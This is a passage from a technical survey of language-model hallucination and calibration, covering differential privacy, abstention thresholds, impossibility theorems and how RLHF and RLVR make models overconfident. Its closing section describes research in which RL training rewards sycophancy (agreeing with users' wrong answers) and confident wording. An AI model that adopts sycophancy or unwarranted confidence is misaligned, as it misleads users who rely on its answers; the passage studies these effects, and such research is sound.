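Training with differential privacy is a way to test a less selective distortion. It adds random noise so that no single example can much influence the finished model. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used a bigram model to compare it with Miao and Kearns's repetition. Each invented fact combined a person, a food and a place. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and the model learned from a sample of 200.

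Repeating selected facts ten times reduced hallucination modestly, but repeating more facts did not always reduce it further. Adding more noise to the counts steadily increased hallucination. Most possible pairs of items never occur in the training sample, so their counts start at zero. Because the researchers reset negative counts to zero, noise could only raise the counts of these unseen pairs, which gave the model new ways to generate false combinations.

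Ramesh and colleagues also tested larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data were collected, and had it write articles on the same topics. They also compared VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model pretrained with differential privacy, with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. An automatic checker split each generated article into claims and compared them with the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims the checker found to be supported. A smaller privacy budget means more noise.

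| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, no noise | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, privacy budget 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, privacy budget 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no noise | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| VaultGemma 1B, privacy budget 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |

The private models were less accurate in every comparison, although the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-J with a budget of 16 on AI articles. Human annotators also found fewer supported claims in a sample of the private model's articles on AI. In GPT-J, noise spread the probability for the next token over more candidates, as it had in the bigram model. The order of the candidates stayed the same on articles from GPT-J's original pretraining data, and hallucination hardly changed, but on the new articles the order changed and hallucination increased.

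These results fit the view that spreading probability indiscriminately does harm, but they don't isolate the effect of miscalibration, because noise also prevents a model from learning facts. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a set of fictional facts for 15 rounds, with some facts appearing 60 times in each round. Under the strictest privacy settings, the model learned none of them. Some of the private models' errors may therefore come from missing knowledge rather than from the shape of their distributions.

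Even the helpful kind of miscalibration can have a cost when a model is supposed to discover new facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to propose new materials, derive a lower bound on the expected probability of a true discovery. Apart from small terms, it is

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,(\text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration})$$

where α is the lowest chance that a plausible candidate is true, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the plausible candidates. The bound assumes that calibration doesn't average candidates with known facts. With α = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and a singleton rate of 0.20, a calibrated model has a discovery rate of at least 0.08. A miscalibration of 0.10 halves that guarantee. Miscalibration therefore lowers the floor for discoveries as well as the floor for errors.

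To test this, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, on the same materials data for one, three or five passes. Discoveries had risen with the singleton rate in the models trained for one pass, whose calibration error was about the same at every rate. After three or five passes, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and discoveries stayed roughly flat. The extra passes helped when there were few singletons, but a single pass worked best when there were many.

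Uzunoglu and colleagues tested answer calibration by comparing the model's confidence in its sampled formulas with how often they were right. They also repeated the whole dataset instead of a chosen 5%, so the direct evidence for selective repetition still comes from small models. For birthdays, a model loses almost nothing by concentrating on the dates it knows, because nearly all its guesses about the others would be wrong. In chemistry, the same concentration can also remove correct guesses about materials nobody has recorded yet.

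## What abstaining makes possible

A model that puts less probability on unseen statements can decline to answer instead of repeating familiar facts. This breaks generative calibration, because the people who wrote the training text did not say "I don't know" exactly where the model has gaps. But it need not affect answer calibration, the match between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. The lower bounds on errors concern generative calibration, but users need answer calibration to decide whether to trust an answer.

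### One model, four ways of answering

Suppose a model answers many questions, each with one correct answer and thousands of possible wrong ones. It assigns its most likely answer a probability of 99% on 40% of the questions, 80% on another 30%, and 30% on the last 30%. These probabilities are calibrated, so the most likely answer is right 99%, 80% and 30% of the time, respectively. The model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other answers. The source always gives the correct answer and never abstains.

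The table compares four ways the same model can turn these probabilities into replies. As before, δ is the gap between the total probability of likely texts in the model and in the source.

| Way of answering | Coverage | Errors per 100 questions | Errors per 100 answers | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw an answer at random from the probabilities | 100% | 38.9 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Give the most likely answer | 100% | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.27 |
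| Give it only if confidence is at least 50% | 70% | 6.4 | 9.1 | 0.36 |
| Give it only if confidence is at least 90% | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The first row is generatively calibrated, so by Theorem 2 of Kalai and colleagues its error rate must be at least about 27%. The theorem sets no minimum for the other three rows. In the last row, for example, all of the model's output is above the theorem's threshold, but only 39.6% of the source is, so δ is 0.60, which cancels the rest of the bound. The second row still has an error rate of 27.4% even though the theorem sets no minimum for it, so most of the improvement comes from abstaining.

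The confidence figures are the same in every row. When the model in the last row answers, its confidence is 99% and it is right 99% of the time. These figures have to come from the model's probabilities before it selects an output, or from a number that it states. Sampling the final replies would not work for the last three rows, because all the samples for a question are identical, which would suggest 100% confidence.

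In their journal article, Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". In context, "poorly calibrated" means having a large δ, not having unreliable confidence. A model can have a large δ while its confidence in every answer is exactly right.

### Why errors stay below 1 − t

The last two rows follow a general rule. Let C be the model's confidence in its most likely answer, and suppose that it answers only if C is at least t. Calibration means that answers with confidence c are wrong with probability 1 − c. Averaging over all the answers it gives,

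$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid C\ge t)=\mathbb{E}[\,1-C\mid C\ge t\,]\le 1-t$$

With t = 0.9, at most 10% of the answers can be wrong. The error rate in the example is much lower, at 1%, because all the model's answers above the threshold have a confidence of 99%. Guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1% would require a threshold of 99.9%, and this model would then never answer.

The rule tolerates some miscalibration, but less than one might expect from the ECE. If the ECE is computed separately at each level of confidence, the bound becomes

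$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid C\ge t)\le 1-t+\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{\text{coverage}}$$

A model with an ECE of 0.02 can have an error rate of 6% on questions it answers with 99% confidence, instead of the expected 1%. This happens if those questions make up 40% of the total and account for all of the calibration error. The fewer questions a model answers, the more a given ECE can raise its error rate, so a model that answers rarely especially needs good calibration at high confidence. It also needs good calibration on the questions its users ask, since calibration on trivia does not guarantee calibration on medicine.

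Calibration alone does not determine coverage. A second model might be 72.6% sure of every answer and right 72.6% of the time. It would be as accurate as the first model and equally well calibrated, but it would never answer at a threshold of 90%, and at 70% it would answer everything and get 27.4% wrong. The first model can abstain usefully because its confidence is lower on the questions it would get wrong.

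### Abstention on SimpleQA

Real models fall well short of the example. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models with similar accuracy. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer model got only two fewer answers right per 100 questions and made about a third as many errors. But 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The models also differ in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole difference.

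In the journal article, Kalai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same four models on SimpleQA with and without a simple check. With the check, each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The figures below are derived from the published scores and are approximate because of rounding.

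| Model | Coverage, without → with check | Errors per 100 questions | Errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 28 → 9 | 28 → 13 |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 44 → 14 | 47 → 25 |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 47 → 15 | 49 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 30 → 20 | 45 → 37 |

Abstaining when two sampled answers disagreed removed a third to two thirds of the errors, but it also removed 3 to 13 correct answers per 100 questions. Between 13% and 37% of the remaining answers were still wrong, partly because two samples can agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, both samples will give that answer 64% of the time.

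### Are hallucinations inevitable?

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. To show that a model need not hallucinate, they describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold, for example, or work out 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to any question that neither the database nor the calculator can answer. If the database is correct, the system never makes an error.

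This shows that an error-free system can exist, but not how many questions such a system can answer. The database and calculator are more useful than a model that always abstains, and the calculator can do sums that nobody has ever written down, but together they would answer only a tiny fraction of the questions people ask a chatbot. A language model is useful largely because it can answer questions that nobody listed in advance, and for those it has to estimate whether it is right.

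Kalai and colleagues also argue that knowing when to abstain may be easier than knowing the answer. In their example, a small model with no ability in Māori can simply abstain when asked a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to work out how confident it should be. A model therefore doesn't need high accuracy to avoid errors. Better models would still need to abstain sometimes, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

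The other half of the claim, that base models can't avoid hallucinating, depends on the theorems' conditions. Base models must have a small δ, and their training text must lack some facts that they can't infer. Both conditions are plausible, but neither is logically necessary. Several other impossibility results don't involve calibration, so they could in principle apply to post-trained models too.

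### Validity against breadth

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a generator that sees texts one at a time from an unknown "language", or set of valid texts. The generator has a list of candidate languages, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which may be infinite. Nobody tells it whether its output is valid. It succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, everything it generates is new and valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list.

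In achieving this, the algorithm loses variety. Early on, it generates too broadly, producing texts that belong to some candidate language but not to the true one, which resembles hallucination. Later it keeps narrowing its range to avoid such errors, and may end up generating only a small part of the true language.

Suppose, for example, that the valid texts are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown starting point upwards. The generator's examples range from −40 to 900. It can safely output 901, 902 and so on, because these are valid in every language that fits the examples. But −41 is valid only if the language doesn't start at −40. If every integer is valid, a generator with full breadth must be able to produce −41 and every number below it, and no finite set of examples can show that all of these are safe.

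*On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that this difficulty is general. Suppose a generator eventually has exactly the right range, and a program can check whether a given text is in that range, as is possible for any generator that produces text one token at a time. One could then choose the first candidate language on the list that agrees with the generator on the first n texts. As n grows, every wrong candidate ahead of the true language eventually disagrees with the generator on some text, so the procedure ends up identifying the true language. Classical results from the 1960s and 1970s show that such identification is impossible for most interesting lists, including the one with the whole numbers. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid texts doesn't help if its range must eventually stop changing.

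The theorem assumes that the generator must cover the whole language and that it sees only valid examples. It doesn't apply to a generator that can abstain, because that generator need not cover the whole language. In the example, a generator that doesn't go below −40 makes no errors. It is hard to say how much usefulness is lost this way, because full breadth includes every valid text, however pointless, and a chatbot could lack many of them and still answer nearly all the questions it receives.

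The second assumption matters just as much, because a generator that also sees invalid texts labelled as such can achieve both validity and full breadth for every list that can be numbered. One label marking −41 as invalid would settle the example. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas suggest that feedback in post-training could serve this purpose.

Later work treats breadth as a matter of degree. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies how densely a generator can cover the language if its output must eventually be valid. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the validity requirement and lets a generator make errors forever, as long as they are no more than a fixed fraction of its outputs. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), some texts have priority over others, and a generator that occasionally hallucinates can produce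 the important ones promptly. The paper concludes that hallucination makes breadth possible and can be minimized but not eliminated. That conclusion applies to generators that must be broad, and a model that may decline to answer doesn't have to be.

### Questions that no program can settle

Another argument comes from the theory of computation. In its simplest form, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, so a system that must answer "yes" or "no" to every such question will sometimes be wrong. *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a much later version of the argument for language models that are computable functions.

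A system can avoid all errors by abstaining, provided that "I don't know" doesn't count as a wrong answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much such a system could still answer. His result rests on a classical argument about programs that receive their own text as input. Some print 1 and stop, some print 0 and stop, and others do neither. The system is asked whether a given program prints 1, and it may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

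Suppose the system always replies and is right about every program that prints 1 or 0. Someone could then write a program that passes its input to the system, prints 0 if the reply is "yes", and prints 1 otherwise. If the system is asked whether this program prints 1 when given its own code as input, either reply will be wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

| The system's reply | What the program prints | Result |
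|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0 | The reply is wrong |
| "No" | 1 | The reply is wrong |
| "I don't know" | 1 | No error, but the correct reply was "yes" |

To avoid errors, the system must abstain on a question whose answer anyone could find by running the program. It must abstain on infinitely many such questions, since a lookup table could answer any finite number of them. A system could instead run each program and wait for the result, but it might never reply if the program prints nothing.

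Imamura applies the same result to statements of arithmetic. For any consistent formal theory that is strong enough, no program can always reply while saying "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. This limit doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, so it doesn't affect the calculator's sums.

These theorems assume only that the system is a program. But they are about the worst case over infinitely many questions and imply no particular error rate or coverage. A program could in principle answer any finite test from a table. The theorems also don't explain errors about birthdays, where the difficulty is missing information.

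### Bounds that do not assume calibration

Das and Srivastava mention a learning-theoretic framework by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which hallucination is inevitable even without calibration. A result of this kind needs some other condition to exclude the model that always abstains, which would otherwise be a counterexample. It could, for example, require an answer to every question, count abstentions as errors, or require the model to generalize beyond its examples.

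Das and Srivastava's theorem rules out error-free models that go beyond their training data, assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Abstention is compatible with the theorem if the phrase "I don't know" occurs in the training data, because the model is then repeating a statement it has seen. The theorem doesn't apply to the calculator, which produces unseen sums, because arithmetic distinguishes the correct sums from the rest and so the assumption fails.

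Abstaining is less effective under the memory limits Guo and Li study, because the model assigns some falsehoods exactly the same confidence as the facts. It can still avoid those errors by abstaining, but only if it also withholds correct answers.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong confidence?

Some researchers object that calibration is the wrong way to think about hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination as inaccurate world modeling that a user can observe. Evaluators specify a reference world, which may be a source document, a database or the current state of a web page. They also specify which parts of it the model can see and which source takes precedence if two conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if it contains any claim that is false in that world.

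Liu and colleagues reply to the view that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem. They imagine an agent whose internal picture of a web page omits the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it isn't sure how to complete the task. It then makes no false claim, but it still fails the task, and better calibration wouldn't add the button to its picture of the page.

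By their own definition, however, this agent has not hallucinated. Its problem is low coverage, as with the model that leaves 60% of questions unanswered. If the agent instead said very confidently that the page had no such button, and often made mistakes like this, its confidence would be miscalibrated. The example shows that abstaining doesn't make a model competent, which Kalai and colleagues don't dispute, but it is not evidence that a calibrated model has to make confident mistakes.

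The definition's formal condition also does not fully match its intent. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for wrong beliefs and to exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but training has taught it to sound confident. Yet their formal condition depends only on whether a claim is false. If a model is highly uncertain about when someone was born but states a wrong date anyway, the output is a hallucination under the formal condition and an "incentive error" under the informal one. Kalai and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why hallucinations survive post-training.

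Hu and colleagues take almost the opposite position and treat hallucination as a form of miscalibration. This only seems to contradict Kalai and Vempala's proof that calibrated models must hallucinate, because Hu and colleagues compare the confidence a model expresses with whether its claims are correct, while Kalai and Vempala compare the model's output with its training distribution. The 30% of questions on which the example model is only 30% sure illustrate how much the two comparisons differ.

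| Reply to these questions | Matches the source distribution? | Expressed confidence matches accuracy? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn answer, with no sign of doubt | Yes, in Kalai and Vempala's sense | No | 91% |
| The most likely answer, with "I'm 30% sure" | No | Yes | 70% |
| "I don't know" | No | No answer to assess | 0% |

The first reply is calibrated by Kalai and Vempala's definition but miscalibrated by Hu and colleagues' definition. The second still contains a wrong answer 70% of the time, but the user has been warned. Most of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from the difference in definitions. Hu and colleagues also call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", so it isn't an alternative to the theorems as an explanation of where errors come from.

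A practical disagreement could remain over what developers should preserve. Hu and colleagues observe that base models are often well calibrated and urge developers to stop destroying that calibration in post-training. If that means keeping a reliable measure of confidence, a model needs it to abstain well. If it means keeping the base model's whole distribution over answers and sampling from it, the example model would return to the 38.9% error rate in the first row of the first table. Keeping a wide distribution makes more sense for questions with many good answers, such as what to read next, because variety doesn't cause errors there.

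### What search changes

Search can raise coverage without a lower threshold. Suppose the example model can look things up and finds a reliable page for two thirds of the questions it was only 30% sure about. Its confidence on those rises to 99%, and it is right 99% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, it now answers 60% of all questions instead of 40%, and still gets 1% of its answers wrong. If it answered everything, its error rate would fall from 27.4% to 13.6%.

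The rule about 1 − t still applies, but now to the model's confidence after the search. Suppose the model treats every page it finds as 99% reliable, but the answers it takes from them are right only 90% of the time, perhaps because some pages are out of date or concern another person with the same name. The error rate among all its answers is then 4%, four times as high as before the search, even though the model has more information.

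Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval greatly reduces hallucinations about facts found in documents, because it gives the model access to more of the reference world. But a model can still misread what it finds or fail to resolve a conflict. In one of their constructed examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia and says the country lies on the east coast, above New York. According to the retrieved page, Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model still names a capital and gives a population of two million.

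Hu and colleagues consider retrieval a patch, because the model's own confidence remains miscalibrated and it can't distinguish what it learned in training from what it retrieved. That matters when the model's confidence determines whether it searches. An overconfident model won't look up things it gets wrong, and an underconfident one will waste time on searches it doesn't need. The error rate of the final answers, though, doesn't depend on whether the confidence comes from memory or a retrieved page, as long as it matches how often the answers are right.

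Search can't answer every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may not help a model count the letters in a word, and Liu and colleagues make the same point about questions that require inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Search also can't find a birthday that nobody has published. In the example, the model is still only 30% sure of its answers to a tenth of the questions after searching, and if it gives those answers anyway, seven in ten will be wrong.

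## How reinforcement learning changes calibration

A model can abstain well only if its confidence is reliable. Base models' confidence is mostly reliable for short answers, but developers then train these models further with reinforcement learning. The model generates replies, receives a score called a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to produce replies like those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check of the answer. Both methods can reduce errors while making the model's probabilities too extreme.

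### The first measurements

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran what they called a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked very poorly calibrated, which didn't surprise the researchers because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward.

Adjusting the models' temperature, T, largely fixed the problem. This means raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, which flattens the distribution if T is above 1. With T = 2.5, a split of 95% to 5% between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. The same temperature worked for three different evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence in a consistent way. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

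OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. It plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as its confidence. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions scored about equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, but RLHF greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about common misconceptions.

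Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from academic experiments on smaller open models.

### How a reward sharpens probabilities

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Let π₀ be the starting model's distribution over replies to a question, π the new distribution, and r(y) the reward for reply y. Training then maximizes

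$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's replies. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

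$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is fixed, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a model faces many similar questions that it finds difficult. On each one it gives a first answer a probability of 0.6 and a second answer 0.4, and these answers are right 60% and 40% of the time, so the model is calibrated. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model can't tell on which questions the second answer is right, so the average rewards for the two answers are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 1.5 to 11.1 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.92.

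| Penalty β | Probability of first answer | How often it is right | Errors in sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 60% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 60% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 60% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 60% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% | 40% |
| No penalty | 1 | 60% | 40% |

Errors fall because the model gives the better answer more often, but it has not learned to identify the questions where that answer is wrong. Before training, none of its replies had a probability above 0.6. After training with β = 0.1, about 37 in every 100 replies are wrong answers to which the model gives a probability of 0.92. If each model answered only when at least 90% confident, the original would abstain on all these questions, while the trained model would always give its first answer and be wrong 40% of the time.

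The share of errors in the last column is the average absolute error |y − v|, the improper loss that rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive, and only the penalty counteracts it.

The example also shows why a single temperature can correct much of the miscalibration. A temperature of 5.9 lowers the first answer's probability from 0.92 back to 0.60. On easier questions, where the model starts with a calibrated 90%, the same training raises the probability to 0.99996, and the same temperature lowers it to 85%, close to the original 90%. This works because the answers with higher rewards are the ones the model already gave higher probabilities. If raters liked the style of the second answer and its average reward rose from 0.4 to 0.7, training would give it a probability of 0.64, and no temperature could restore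 the original order.

### Rewards for sounding certain

In RLHF, a reply's reward depends on its wording as well as its content. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with versions that added words expressing certainty or doubt. It reports how a reward model built by OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored the statements, and how often people relied on each kind.

| Wording | People relied on it | Reward score |
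|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 4.0 |
| With a marker of certainty | 89% | 0.8 |
| With a marker of doubt | 10% | −1.9 |

The reward model scored emphatic replies well below plain ones, so it did not simply favor the most confident wording. Its clearest effect was to discourage hedging, since hedged replies scored 5.9 points below plain ones. With β = 1, the formula for π\* would make a hedged reply about 360 times less likely relative to a plain one, whether or not the doubt was justified. People relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatic ones, so a model that drops its hedges will sound confident even if it never writes "certainly".

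Raising the temperature did not solve this problem. Even at the maximum setting, models were still more likely to produce markers of certainty than markers of doubt. A developer could correct the answer probabilities and still have a model that rarely expresses doubt to its users.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. The paper also describes "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of alternatives that may be right.

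Training can make a model overconfident even without a separate reward model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant overconfidence in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use one. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral models.

### Six open models before and after tuning

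Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied the overall effect of post-training by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format that users normally see. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the option letters.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned in chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat |
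|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate and less well calibrated than its base model. On average, the ECE rose by 0.13 with the plain prompt and by a further 0.03 in the chat format, so most of the increase came from the training rather than the format. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

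Tuning does not always harm calibration. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs’ Internal Confidence?* (2024) compared pretrained and tuned models using three ways of extracting confidence from token probabilities, and found that expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after tuning for some combinations of model and task.

### Rewards that check only the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't use human raters, and if it scores only the final answer, tone can't affect the reward. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

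A widely used RLVR method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to each question and compares their rewards. The adjustment for reply i is in proportion to its advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma}$$

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of eight replies are correct, m is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so each correct reply has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. The pressure stops only when all the replies in a group earn the same reward. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) distinguishes the harm from rewarding outcomes alone from a separate failure that occurs when GRPO divides by σ.

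In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimizes cross-entropy on the correct option. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples each from CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions, and an OpenAI dataset for judging whether a prompt is safe. They removed the penalty for diverging from the starting model, as many developers now do. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the final choice.

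| Task and model | Errors and ECE at start | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 33%, 0.30 | 31%, 0.07 | 26%, 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA, 4B | 23%, 0.21 | 21%, 0.09 | 18%, 0.17 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 19%, 0.17 | 19%, 0.06 | 16%, 0.15 |
| Moderation, 1.7B | 18%, 0.16 | 16%, 0.04 | 12%, 0.12 |
| Moderation, 4B | 26%, 0.24 | 12%, 0.05 | 11%, 0.11 |
| Moderation, 8B | 18%, 0.17 | 12%, 0.04 | 11%, 0.11 |

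GRPO lowered the ECE in every row, but only because the models made fewer errors. Their confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer before and after training, and the ECE of a model that is always fully confident equals its error rate. SFT reduced errors less, but it made the models' confidence vary more and match their accuracy better. On two other datasets not used in training, SFT again gave the lower ECE for all three model sizes, while GRPO gave the higher accuracy in five of six cases.

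This fits the theory that a proper loss favors calibration, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. Reasoning changes what the probability of the final token means. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question from the starting models, and the final choice had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite choice, the model changed its choice in at least 92% of cases, again with near certainty.

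The final token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the preceding text, and its probability indicates how clear that conclusion is. Doubt about the answer would show up earlier, for instance if separate attempts reached different choices through their reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that RLVR can't restore calibration because it has practically no samples with calibrated confidence to reinforce. That shortage would hinder any reward applied to whole replies, but a right-or-wrong reward wouldn't favor such samples even if they were common.

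### Fewer errors, less informative confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured calibration before and after GRPO on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-8B, also without a penalty, and tested it on five sets of problems, most of them from competitions. Over about 120 training steps, the model's average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The table gives averages over the five sets.

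| Confidence from | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence (PCE) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Stated number | Before | 46% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Stated number | After | 57% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, but Ma and colleagues still conclude that RLVR damages calibration. They argue that the ECE can improve just because accuracy does, so they rely on the positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, PCE can't be higher than the ECE, yet it is for token probabilities after training, as the third-to-last and second-to-last columns show. The published PCE figures are therefore probably averages over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the overconfident part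 of the model's output became more overconfident, even though the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers shrank. For stated confidence, both measures improved.

Discrimination fell in both cases, and this is the clearer loss. After training, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. These scores are therefore almost useless to a user who wants the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Adjusting the temperature can't help, because doing so for a single confidence score doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

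ECE also fell in most of the other tests. For Qwen3-14B it fell on all five sets of problems, and for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on four of the five. On two sets of programming tasks it fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.39. On HumanEval+, an easier set, accuracy rose from 90% to 94%, but ECE rose slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083.

Without a term to preserve variety, any mixture of correct replies earns the same reward. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the best policy in this case puts all its probability on one correct reply, but their appendix supports only a weaker claim. Their conclusion does hold for questions like those in the 60–40 example, where the model can't tell which answer is right. The first answer has the highest expected reward, so the best policy gives it all the probability, though the wording can vary.

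### Training a model to agree

RLHF can also reward sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. If a model becomes more confident in an answer because the user suggested it, its confidence no longer depends only on the evidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training that rewards sycophancy also harms calibration on ordinary questions.

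Sahoo planted wrong answers in prompts and trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with the planted answer, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and gained 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. Unlike the two RLVR experiments, this one kept a penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0.1). For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned a second copy on 3,000 correct trivia answers.

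| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
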